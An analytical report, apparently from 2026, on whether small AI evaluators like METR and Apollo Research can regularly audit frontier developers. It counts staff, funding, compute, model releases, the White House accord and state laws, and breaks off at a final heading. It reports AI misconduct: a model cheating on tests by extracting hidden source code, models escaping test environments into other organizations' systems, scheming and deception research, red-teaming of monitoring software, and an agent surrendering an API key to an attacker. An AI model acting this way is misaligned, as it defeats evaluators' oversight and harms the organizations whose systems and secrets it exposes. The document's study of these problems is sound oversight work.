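# Can Small AI Evaluation Organizations Audit Frontier Developers Regularly? Staff, Money, Compute and Time

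## Recurring audits and the organizations asked to do them

A frontier developer is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models of the day. A few small specialist evaluators do much of the independent testing of these models for dangerous abilities or behavior. The two mentioned most often are METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and Apollo Research. Policy researchers also name them as candidates for the larger job of regularly checking whether developers keep their own safety promises.

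METR had about 35 staff in August 2026, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider article. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. If all six chose METR, it would have fewer than six people for each company, counting its managers and operations staff. The companies are not required to choose METR, and an auditor hired "to monitor model safety" could do a great deal of work or rather little, depending on what the audit covers.

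### Safety frameworks, evaluations and audits

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will test for catastrophic risks and what it will do when they appear. These risks include chemical or biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI systems. In a typical framework, the developer names levels of capability that would concern it, promises to test whether its models have reached them, and commits to stronger safeguards if they have. Twelve companies had published a framework by May 2025, according to Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. They point out that the employees who carry out a framework know whether the company follows it, but customers, governments, rival developers and much of the company's own staff do not.

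A model evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one of METR's methods, which is to give models a large set of tasks that people have also completed and score each task's difficulty by how long the people took. In June 2026 METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that was not yet public. 金融界 reported that the model cheated repeatedly on complex tests, in some cases by extracting hidden source code to find the right answer. METR wrote up its findings and gave them to OpenAI before the release. Such cheating adds to the work, because evaluators have to check how the model got a high score before they can rely on it. But an evaluator can do all of this without knowing who at OpenAI approves a release or on what evidence, because the evaluation concerns only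 the model.

A compliance audit is an independent check of whether a developer did what it promised in its safety framework, using records and interviews as well as tests. Homewood and colleagues give a mock example. Suppose a developer has promised to keep its safety case (the written argument that a model is safe enough to use) accurate after release. The developer, or a firm that it hires, first breaks this promise into controls, meaning procedures concrete enough for a yes or a no:

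- two team members have the job of monitoring the safety case;
- engineers on call have a protocol for escalating incidents;
- product managers have a system for sorting user feedback;
- staff review the threat model every quarter;
- staff meet to check the safety case after each release.

The auditor then tests a random selection of the controls and notes any deviations. Checking these five requires documents, minutes and conversations with staff, but nobody has to run the model. Other commitments in the same framework, such as a promise to test for a dangerous ability, could well require the auditor to run it, and the audit would then include a model evaluation.

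The work an audit takes depends on what evidence the auditor examines. An auditor who reads only organization charts and board minutes will finish quickly but learn little about daily practice. Homewood and colleagues add further layers of evidence, starting with internal reports and approval emails, then staff interviews and walkthroughs, then technical material such as system logs, evaluation results and the auditor's own tests. Each layer supports firmer findings but takes more of the auditor's and the developer's time.

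A developer with weak promises can pass a compliance audit, because the auditor checks only whether the developer kept them. Some writers want auditors to judge whether the promises were adequate too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as verifying a developer's safety and security claims and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. It says that no audits in this full sense existed at the end of 2025, though it counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first to reach the lowest of its four grades. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reports that Illinois passed an auditing regime of the narrower kind in July 2026, which measures companies against their own promises.

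In an embedded evaluation, outside evaluators work inside the developer with access to some of its internal systems. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes one done for a risk report that METR published in May 2026. A METR researcher spent some weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat the software the company uses to monitor its own AI agents. This kind of work can be used in an evaluation or an audit. The researcher was testing whether a safeguard worked, and a compliance auditor would also want to know that if the developer had promised in its framework that it did.

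### Why one audit is not enough

A recurring audit is a compliance audit that an auditor repeats on a fixed schedule, at each major model release, or both. The argument for repeating it is that the subject of the audit changes quickly.

The most visible changes are to models. Developers release new ones, and they also adjust the model behind an existing product and the software around it. Brundage and colleagues write that a conclusion that was accurate at the time of an audit may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They also found that developers frequently update their systems without giving outsiders the access to assess them again, so most existing assessments cover a system at only one point in time.

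Safeguards change too. Google DeepMind has written that it expects its concrete security measures "to evolve substantially", which Homewood and colleagues quote as an example of a commitment that is hard to audit. The frameworks are also changing. OpenAI described the risk thresholds in its first framework as "speculative" and subject to further refinement. A developer that rewrites a commitment may have to rewrite the controls under it, which gives the auditor new items to test. A second audit is therefore more than a repeat of the first, though it should still be cheaper because the auditor already knows the company and the contracts are in place.

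Opinions differ on how often to repeat a review. Homewood and colleagues discuss three ways to time one. A company that commissions reviews whenever it likes can pick the moments when it expects to look good. Annual reviews are the norm in many other industries and give outsiders something to rely on, but a year is a long time in AI, and employees may behave better than usual around the expected date. Reviews triggered by a release or an incident happen when the risk is highest, but they may delay the release, which companies are likely to resist. The paper settles on a review every 12 months, even in the most demanding version of its proposal, because the benefit of more frequent reviews may not justify the extra cost.

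That is hard to reconcile with findings that go out of date in weeks. Brundage and colleagues address this by splitting the work into deep periodic assessments of things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture; extra reviews after releases and serious incidents; and automated monitoring of whatever changes from day to day. A bill before the Massachusetts legislature in November 2026 would split the work similarly, requiring annual compliance audits and, roughly every four months, independent evaluations of the catastrophic risk from models, Irwin reports. For a small evaluator, which of these schedules it has to meet matters much more than which audit method it uses.

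After its May 2026 report on models in use inside four companies, METR concluded that periodically assessing a whole company was much more promising for risks from misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend) than the usual practice of assessing one model at its public release. A model can be in use inside the company well before any release. A fixed schedule would also let the evaluator avoid the rush before a launch, at least for the parts of an audit that do not depend on the newest model.

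### METR and Apollo Research

METR (pronounced "meter", short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research) began in 2022 as ARC Evals, a group within the Alignment Research Center. Beth Barnes, who had left OpenAI that year, founded the group and still runs it. According to AI Engineer's directory entry *AI evaluation and safety research*, the group took its present name in 2023. It became an independent nonprofit at the end of that year. METR says its purpose is to understand whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. For most of its history it measured what agents can do on a computer. More recently it has studied whether they might take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain those actions. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments. It also prototyped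 the idea behind safety frameworks, which is that developers should scale their safeguards to the measured capabilities of their models. METR is funded mainly by donations. It takes no money from AI companies but accepts free use of their models.

Apollo Research is about a year younger, having described itself as one year old on 29 May 2024 (Apollo Research, 2024). Its founders built it to address a single danger they call scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Its researchers showed for the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit that a language model under pressure could strategically deceive its users. In 2024 they tested OpenAI's o1 model before its public release and published evidence that frontier models can scheme. In 2025 Apollo ran evaluations for all the major developers, according to Apollo Research's *About Apollo*. It has also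 advised one developer on the part of its safety framework that covers deceptive AI. Apollo has been a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit, since 2026.

Neither organization began as an auditor. In May 2025, Homewood and colleagues compared six kinds of firm that could review compliance, including accounting, consulting and law firms. They rated evaluators such as METR and Apollo highest on knowledge of AI but low on experience of compliance reviews, of which the evaluators had done none. They also noted the evaluators' "limited organizational capacity". METR has since reviewed several of the risk assessments that companies write about themselves, which has given it practice in weighing a developer's claims, though not in testing individual controls.

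### What can run short

How much auditing these organizations can do depends on skilled people, money, compute (the computing power that models and tests run on) and time with the model. A shortage of each causes different problems, and fixing one shortage may not help with another.

In the summer of 2026, Barnes said that METR could raise the funds it needed and was limited instead by the supply of talent, 金融界 reported, and her colleague Neev Parikh said that the shortage restricted how many questions the team could study.

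A shortage of money forces managers to spend more time fundraising and makes it harder to hire and keep staff. Apollo Research reported that in its first year, fundraising took a significant part of its leaders' time, at the expense of the work itself. It also reported that some people it hoped to hire or keep took industry jobs because it could not make firm offers quickly enough or match the salaries they expected. From outside, a shortage of money can look like a shortage of people. The way to tell the two apart is to ask whether more money would have filled the posts.

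With too little compute, an evaluator runs fewer tasks and repeats each one fewer times, so its results are less certain. Homewood and colleagues warn that many system-level tests need computing resources that auditors may not have. An evaluator that relies on free use of the developers' models can test only as much as the developers allow. The need for compute is probably growing. In November 2026, METR added tasks to its test suite that would take people far longer than the original ones, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities they track are getting harder to measure.

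Time with the model is the one resource that an evaluator cannot get by raising money or hiring staff. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence when an assessment that draws on non-public information takes place, and an assessment done before a release has to end by the launch date. Unfinished tests on that date and a report full of caveats are signs that the evaluator had too little time. A larger team can run more tests at once, but some work, such as following up a strange result, has to be done one step at a time.

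### Person-months and audit share

Two measures make it possible to compare the evaluators' staff with the work. A person-month is one person working full time for one month, so four people who spend six weeks on an audit use six person-months. The audit share is the fraction of an evaluator's staff time that goes to audits and not to research, management, security or fundraising. The effort available for audits in a year is then:

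*person-months for audits = number of staff × 12 × audit share*

An organization of 35 people has 420 person-months of staff time a year. If, for illustration, it spent a quarter of that time on audits, it would have 105 person-months for them, or 17.5 for each of six developers.

No evaluator can bring its audit share close to one, partly because it also has to spend on security. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key to its account for public models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an access point METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and increased its security spending. An auditor of several developers would hold more of their secrets and would presumably have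 to spend even more.

Evaluators also spend time on research, and one that cut it to make room for audits would soon be using tests that were too easy for the newest models. For now, people have to design the replacements. METR recently asked AI models to propose new evaluations, and its researchers scored the results and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America.

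## How many developers, releases and audits there are to cover

Whether an evaluator has enough person-months depends on how many companies need an audit and how often. There are four frontier developers under a strict definition and about twenty under a loose one. Each might need one audit a year or one for every major model it releases.

### Which developers to count

METR's May 2026 assessment covered four companies. Four is a useful lower figure because one evaluator has managed it, although METR assessed risk rather than compliance with a framework.

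Six companies have promised to hire an external auditor: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, the developer of Grok. They are the signatories of the September 2026 White House accord on AI safety.

Twelve companies had published a safety framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). They are the six signatories of the accord and Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft and Naver. Homewood and colleagues also counted twelve in May 2025, so the total had not grown in seven months. Twelve is the relevant number for compliance audits, because an auditor has nothing to check compliance against if a company has no framework.

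The twelve frameworks differ too much for an auditor to use the same checklist for every company. Nvidia and Cohere concentrate on risks in particular fields, while xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores. All twelve companies state some intention to have their conduct overseen, but METR found that three of them, Cohere, Nvidia and xAI, did not set out when or how often they would evaluate their models. An auditor would therefore have had no timetable to hold those three to, at least under the frameworks of December 2025.

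The largest count of developers is the twenty companies that have promised to publish a safety framework, sixteen of them at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 and four since. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six of the twenty had still published nothing in late 2025: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices.

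Three of those six (01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu AI) are Chinese. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two other leading Chinese developers, are not among the twenty. These gaps matter outside China too. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* record that in August 2026 Google began offering its cloud customers a preview of GLM 5.2, a model from Zhipu AI, which now calls itself Z.ai. Zhipu AI had no published framework when METR drew up its list.

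### Major releases in a year

Developers release far more models than anyone would want to audit individually, including voice models, image generators and small, cheap versions of larger models. A workable rule is to count a release as major when a developer makes a general-purpose model available to ordinary customers and the model is at or near the top of the developer's range. This rule excludes small models, previews, and models built for a single field such as coding or cybersecurity. It includes cheaper models that nearly match the flagship, because customers may well use them more.

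| Developer | Major releases, 5 December 2025 to 5 December 2026 | Number | Shortest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.6 (5 Feb), Opus 4.7 (16 Apr), Opus 4.8 (28 May), Fable 5 (9 June), Opus 5 (24 July), Fable 5.1 (1 Sept), Opus 5.5 (22 Sept), Fable 5.2 (9 Nov) | 8 | 12 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 (11 Dec), GPT-5.4 (5 Mar), GPT-5.5 (23 Apr), GPT-5.6 Sol (9 July), GPT-6 Astra (3 Sept), GPT-6.1 Sol (29 Sept), GPT-6.2 Astra (17 Nov) | 7 | 26 days |
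| xAI | Grok 4.20 (14 Apr), Grok 4.3 (27 May), Grok 4.5 (8 July), Grok 4.6 (12 Aug), Grok 4.7 (21 Sept) | 5 | 35 days |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon (13 Oct), Gemini 4 Neon (18 Nov) | 2 | 36 days |

The total is 22, which is a minimum because it leaves out Meta and Nvidia. Most of Anthropic's dates come from its *Release notes*, but it announced Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The OpenAI dates come from endoflife.date, an independent site that tracks software releases and retirements, and they match OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The date for Grok 4.5 comes from xAI's *Release Notes*, where xAI also announced Grok 4.7. The date for Grok 4.6 is the day it appeared in xAI's documentation, according to Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026). The dates for Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3 come from Google Cloud's *Grok 4.20* and *Grok 4.3*, and xAI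 may have launched both models earlier.

Some of the choices about which models to count are debatable. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.3-Codex in February as a coding model, but it also has general abilities. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of GPT-6 Astra, a week before GPT-6.1 Sol. Counting GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Sol would bring OpenAI to nine releases and cut the shortest gap between them to seven days. Anthropic would have twelve releases if its smaller Sonnet and Haiku models counted.

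A smaller model that is left out may still need checking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 states that the model does not advance the company's capability frontier. Anthropic still ran the tests its framework calls for, and it rated the model's alignment risk as very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. An auditor checking whether Anthropic always runs those tests would have to look at Sonnet 5 as well.

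The rule lowers Google's total the most. It excludes Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google still labelled a preview in August, and all the cheaper Flash models. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. It had reached version 3.8 by 2 September, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026). In October Google retired version 3.7 and began automatically sending customers' requests for it to version 3.8. Anyone relying on an evaluation of 3.7 would then have been using a model it did not cover.

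Google released models even faster in the autumn. In November, Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, described Gemini 4 Neon as Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). Only Argon and Neon meet the rule. Neon replaced Argon in the Gemini app about five weeks after Argon's general release (Constantin, *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*, 2026). An evaluator who started on Argon at its general release and took six weeks would have reported on a model that the app no longer used.

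Anthropic's schedule has the same effect on METR's published work. METR published its review of the company's sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6 on 12 March, five weeks after the model's launch, according to METR's *Updates*. It also reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and published the reviews on 20 October and 5 November. By then Anthropic had launched Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. METR published summaries of pre-release evaluations for two of the 22 major models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.5.

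The releases also come in bunches. Nine of the 22 fell in the eleven weeks between 1 September and 18 November, and the last three came within ten days. An evaluator staffed for the average month would have been badly short of people in September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new model, Opus 5* (2026) describes a shift in the industry from blockbuster launches to rapid improvements in capability, cost and speed. If that continues, the number of releases will become a worse measure of how much has changed, since a developer can spread the same progress over more launches.

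### Changes that no release count shows

METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses them, so testing before release does not adequately manage the risk. A model used inside the company may have access to internal systems that customers' copies lack, and the company may never sell it.

Incidents in 2026 strengthened the argument, because an auditor relying on a release calendar would not have known when to look for them. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organizations' systems without authorization. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents in which models got beyond their test environments.

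Internal models add several tasks to an audit. The auditor has to rely on the company to find out which models exist, whereas anyone can look up a public release. It then has to learn who uses each model, what the model can access and how the company monitors it. The answers can change whenever a team connects a model to another system, so the auditor might need to ask again a few months later even if the company has released nothing new.

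Some released models also need more than one examination. Anthropic launched Fable 5 together with Mythos 5 and described Fable as a Mythos-class model that it had made safe for general use. The launch counts once in the table, but an auditor would have two sets of safeguards to check. Anthropic suspended access to both models three days later, on 12 June, and began restoring it on 1 July. It later changed Fable 5's biology safeguards to block fewer harmless requests, and its *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists this update among its announcements. The change came without a new model, but an auditor would want to check whether the new safeguards still stopped harmful requests.

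Developers also adjust how existing models run. OpenAI reported that in January 2026 it reduced the time GPT-5.2 spent thinking on some settings, and accidentally lowered another setting in the process. It restored that setting on 4 February. A model that thinks for longer can often solve harder problems, so an evaluator who tested GPT-5.2 during those weeks might have measured a weaker system than the one customers had afterwards.

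Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, also changed several times in 2026. It began the year at version 2.2, moved to version 3.0 in February, and had reached version 3.4 by the time of the index in METR's *Published company policies*. An auditor reviewing Anthropic's whole year would have to work out which of six versions applied on each date before deciding whether the company had kept its promises. Most of the revisions may have been small, but the auditor would have to read them to find out.

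### The White House accord

The strongest current reason to expect more audits is a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of the six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. The text fits on one page, with the signatures on another. Mascellino describes four layers of control that the companies agreed to set up for their frontier models:

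- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

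The words "or evaluator" allow an organization such as METR to do the audit. The inclusion of training also brings internal models into scope, at least on paper. But the auditor would check the controls named in the accord, not the company's own safety framework, so a company could commission the audit it promised in Washington and still have nobody check most of the commitments in its framework.

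The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The companies will also "aim" to have the independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance with the accord, The Jerusalem Post reported.

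Under these dates, a company may hire an auditor a month before it has to settle the standards the auditor would apply. Its board committee may meet just a month after the hiring, too early to see the results of any deep audit. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditor has no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet every deadline by signing a contract and holding a meeting, without a completed audit. The companies also have not said how often the auditor must repeat the work.

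A company would also face no penalty for missing them. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the administration announced no means of enforcement and that Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and self-police. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and accepted that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that the accord was a start and not the only thing the companies would ever do. For now, the accord will lead to only as many audits as the six companies choose to buy.

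### What the law requires

Existing law mostly requires developers to have a framework, but does not make them pay an outsider to check it. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. According to the passage that METR quotes, the framework must describe, among other things, how the company defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act, which also covers frontier developers, appears to require a recurring external audit.

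The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet their obligations under the AI Act. Its signatories promise to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, which gives an auditor something concrete to test. The Code also provides for outside evaluation of some models, but it does not appear to require external audits of the whole company on a fixed schedule.

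These rules may still create some demand for audits. A developer that is legally required to comply with a framework has a reason to want independent evidence that it did, particularly if a regulator or court may ask for it later. It is hard to guess how many companies will pay for such evidence without being ordered to.

Illinois has gone further with the auditing regime that Irwin describes, and the Massachusetts bill would go further still, with an annual audit and an evaluation every four months. Each company would therefore have four outside checks a year, for a total of 24 if the bill covered the six signatories of the accord.

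A national audit requirement looks unlikely soon. Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation and that Congress is at an impasse. The number of mandatory audits will therefore probably depend on the states, and on whether several of them accept the same audit. If Illinois and Massachusetts each required a separate audit, a developer with customers in both would need two.

### Low, middle and high demand

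The counts of companies and releases give three cases for the number of audits a year.

| Case | Companies | Schedule | Audits a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | The six signatories of the accord | One audit a year | 6 |
| Middle | The twelve with published frameworks | One audit a year | 12 |
| High | The same twelve | One audit a year, plus a review at each major release | At least 34 |

The low case already assumes more than the companies have promised, since the accord does not commit them to repeat an audit every year. The middle case assumes an audit every 12 months, the interval Homewood and colleagues recommend, for every company that has something to audit. That would require either new laws or voluntary agreement from companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, which have frameworks but did not sign the accord.

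The high case adds the 22 major releases to the 12 annual audits, because Brundage and colleagues think releases should trigger extra reviews. Reviewing one release should take much less work than auditing a whole company, so going from 12 audits to 34 would not nearly triple the work. An auditor could also review all of a developer's new models together once a quarter, which would have cut the year's 22 release reviews to 12 and the total to 24. However, customers might then use a model for up to three months before the auditor looked at it.

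If METR and Apollo Research split the audits equally, each would do three in the low case and 17 in the high case. In the high case, one of them would start a new audit or review every eleven days on average. Even in the low case, the audits may be hard to spread over the year, because the six companies have the same deadline for hiring an auditor and could all want their first audit to begin in January 2027.

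## METR: staff, money and hiring

METR's staff is small for three to 17 audits a year. In 2026, donors promised it enough money to hire more people, but METR's leaders doubt it can find them.

### Staff

According to 金融界, the figure of 35 staff comes from Business Insider, whose reporter visited METR's office in July 2026. In late November METR listed 25 technical staff and seven operations staff on its team page. Those 32 exclude leaders and policy staff. Adding Barnes and METR's president, Chris Painter, brings the count to 34, and the full total is probably a few higher. Any growth since July has therefore probably been modest.

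The 25 technical staff matter most for audits because they can run tests and judge a developer's technical evidence. Together they have 300 person-months a year. A quarter of that is 75 person-months, or 12.5 for each of the six developers that signed the White House accord. Policy staff could add to this by reading frameworks and interviewing employees. But some of the technical staff do work that has little to do with auditing. One is Tom Cunningham, an economist who previously worked at OpenAI and joined METR in 2025. In late 2025 METR was also studying how much AI speeds up the work of about 40 software developers.

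METR wrote in a job advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, that its evaluations "are not yet consistently run with the scale, reliability, and speed" needed for a formal role in regulation. The person it hires will connect new models to METR's software, check the results and keep several evaluations on track at once. In June 2026 METR was hiring researchers mainly for this team, and it wanted engineering skill more than scientific originality. That is probably the right priority for an organization that may soon have to repeat the same assessment many times.

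### Donations and spending

METR received its first large grant in October 2024 through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative based at the conference organization TED. Donors gave about $38 million to Canary, a collaboration between METR and the research organization RAND to develop and deploy tests for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million of that went to METR, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024).

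The grant was about twice what METR spent that year. In the year ending December 2024, METR took in $13.64 million and spent $8.23 million, according to the tax filing in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. Donations made up 99.7% of its income and investments made up the rest, with no income reported from services. METR ended the year with $5.40 million in net assets, enough for about eight months at the same rate of spending.

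A year later, METR told donors that it could use about $5 million in 2026 for each of its three main areas of work: measuring what AI agents can do, assessing the risk from each company, and studying how well software can monitor AI agents. The total of about $15 million was nearly double its spending in 2024.

Donors offered far more than that. On 14 August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in the previous six months. Its plans for the money include studying autonomous capabilities, tracking recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems), testing monitoring systems, assessing risks and investigating incidents. The last three overlap with an auditor's work, but METR did not name compliance audits among its plans. The commitments are also only promises to pay, so METR cannot spend the whole sum at once if donors spread their payments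 over several years.

METR's donors include employees of the trading firm Jane Street, foundations such as Pew, Packard and Schmidt Sciences, and the British government's AI Security Institute. METR also earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI.

### How long the money would last

Suppose that each member of staff costs METR $600,000 a year, including salary, benefits, office space, security and everything else. Then:

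*$71,000,000 ÷ $600,000 per person-year ≈ 118 person-years*

*118 person-years ÷ 35 people ≈ 3.4 years*

At an assumed $600,000 per person per year, one person-month would cost $50,000. The true cost could well be higher. The middle of METR's advertised salary range for researchers in June 2026 was about $394,000, and in 2024 its total spending was about twice its wage bill. If that ratio still held and the average salary were $394,000, each person would cost about $800,000 a year, and the money would last 35 people about two and a half years. Operations staff may earn less than researchers, which would bring the average down.

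Either way, METR can pay its present team for some time, so money does not limit it at its current size. Barnes told Business Insider that ideally she would expand the team many times over. At $600,000 per person, a staff of 105, three times the present number, would cost $63 million a year and use up the commitments in less than 14 months. METR could afford more than 230 people if it raised $71 million every six months, but donors made these commitments during an unusually alarming year for AI and might not repeat them. Money could therefore become a limit before METR reached the size Barnes wants.

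### Whether talent is the limit

METR's salary offers support Barnes's view that the organization is short of talent rather than money. If it could hire easily, it would have had little reason to raise its offers so fast.

| Date of advertisement | Post | Salary range |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Research scientist | $158,000–$365,000 |
| March 2026 | Member of technical staff (research) | $250,000–$450,000 |
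| June 2026 | Member of technical staff (research) | $285,548–$503,116 |
| June 2026 | Cloud infrastructure engineer | $285,548–$428,581 |
| August 2026 | Member of technical staff (cyberforensics) | $402,048–$578,583 |

The bottom of METR's pay range for new researchers rose by 14% between March and June 2026. By June, it was higher than what any employee or officer named in METR's 2024 tax filing had received, even counting benefits and pay from related organizations.

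Unfilled posts are weaker evidence of difficulty hiring than they seem. METR opened its research post on 10 March and was still advertising it on 9 June, and it was willing to pay exceptional candidates well above the top of the range (METR, 2026). However, METR had merged all its research vacancies into this one advertisement, so it would probably have left it open however many people it hired. Between March and June, METR hired researchers from leading PhD programs, gave full-time jobs to some of its infrastructure contractors and recruited an experienced chief operating officer. It credited these hires to strong interest from candidates and generous donors.

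The infrastructure post is better evidence because it was a single, well-defined job. METR wanted someone with at least eight years of experience to run the cloud systems its evaluations depend on. It opened the post on 24 March, and the post was still open 11 weeks later, though that is not very long for a senior job.

METR's own requirements also narrow the field. According to METR's *Careers* page, candidates may have to pass a coding test, take-home work, technical and behavioral interviews, and a trial of about two days in the office. Technical staff normally work in Berkeley three to five days a week. As a nonprofit, METR can sponsor skilled-worker visas outside the annual lottery, which gives it an advantage over the companies in hiring from abroad. As METR hires faster, its researchers are likely to spend more of their time on interviews and training, which lowers the audit share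 while the organization is trying to raise its capacity.

METR offers base salaries that it describes as competitive with those of the top AI companies, but it has no shares to give. People who leave a company that might multiply in value could lose shares worth much more than any difference in salary. Painter told Business Insider that more company employees might accept that loss if there were a clear system of regulation for METR to work within. He thought the field could then grow very quickly.

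Some people left frontier companies without waiting for regulation. Benton wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that he had left Anthropic in late August and would soon join METR. He thought competition was pushing every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and he expected much worse incidents if that continued. International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) reported that Josh Engels left Google for independent safety research at about the same time. He was on METR's technical staff by November.

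These moves show that some researchers will leave a frontier developer for METR, but not that enough will. 金融界 reported that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter warning that AI might be advancing faster than people could control it. Thirty-five of them would be enough to double METR's staff, but signing a letter is much easier than giving up shares, and only some would have the right skills.

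Barnes used to give money more weight. In an earlier appeal for donations to METR, she wrote that the central constraint was adding excellent researchers and engineers, and that recruiting was "to some degree, constrained by our fundraising" because pay at AI companies was rising so fast. This is consistent with what she said in 2026, since METR was short of people both times and lack of money was at first one of the reasons. METR has since raised its salaries and secured the $71 million in commitments, so money should now explain less of the shortage.

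Barnes is probably right about the next year or so. Donors can promise money faster than METR can test, hire and train people, and no salary METR is likely to offer can match the companies' shares. But the claim applies best to people who could work on frontier models at the companies. A compliance audit also needs people who can investigate records and interview staff, and METR has begun to look for some. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics* asks for experience investigating severe security incidents and welcomes a background in law enforcement or accident investigation. The successful candidate would work inside a developer for up to several weeks at a time, probably with one to four colleagues. A team of five would put about a fifth of METR's technical staff at one company.

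### Security

An evaluator has to protect developers' secrets however small its staff is. METR sorts its data into four levels of sensitivity. A company-wide audit would draw heavily on the highest level, which includes information about how a company designs and trains its models, when it will release them and what has gone wrong internally.

The two incidents that METR disclosed on 31 August 2026 show how much work protection takes. METR (2026) reported that the first began in March with a personal server that one researcher was using to manage AI agents. The researcher had put the server's control panel on the public internet behind a Google login. The researcher had written the software with AI, and a bug in it silently turned the login off. An attacker found the server, asked one of the agents for the key to METR's account for public models, and got it. Over three weeks the attacker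 used credits worth about $600,000, the assumed cost of employing one person for a year.

METR was slow to notice because its staff were accustomed to heavy usage and strange error messages during large evaluations. A developer had also given it the credits for free, so no large bill arrived, and METR had no way to set a spending limit on the key. The researcher had no access to private models or confidential information, which limited the damage.

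In May attackers used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses and tried to trick staff into revealing their passwords. At about the same time, METR accidentally exposed a tool for searching its database. The database was supposed to contain nothing sensitive, but METR had mistakenly included some output from sensitive models. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR paid a reward. METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered the flaw.

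METR lost working time as well as money. After a tip that hackers were targeting it, METR turned off nearly all its public services and its staff's access to sensitive data while it worked out how far the attack had gone. If this had happened during an audit, the auditors would have had to stop work on the confidential evidence, and the developer might not have delayed its release to make up for the lost time.

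Some of METR's security costs are permanent. It has hired a head of security, plans to add a full-time security engineer and has bought more help from Calif, its security consultancy. It now reviews any application a researcher wants to put online and keeps its public systems separate from its internal ones. Two security staff are almost 6% of a 35-person organization but only 2% of a 100-person one, and a very small evaluator would struggle to afford even two. Growth would lower the cost of security per person, unless the number of secrets and attackers' interest grew just as fast.

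### Free credits and developers' money

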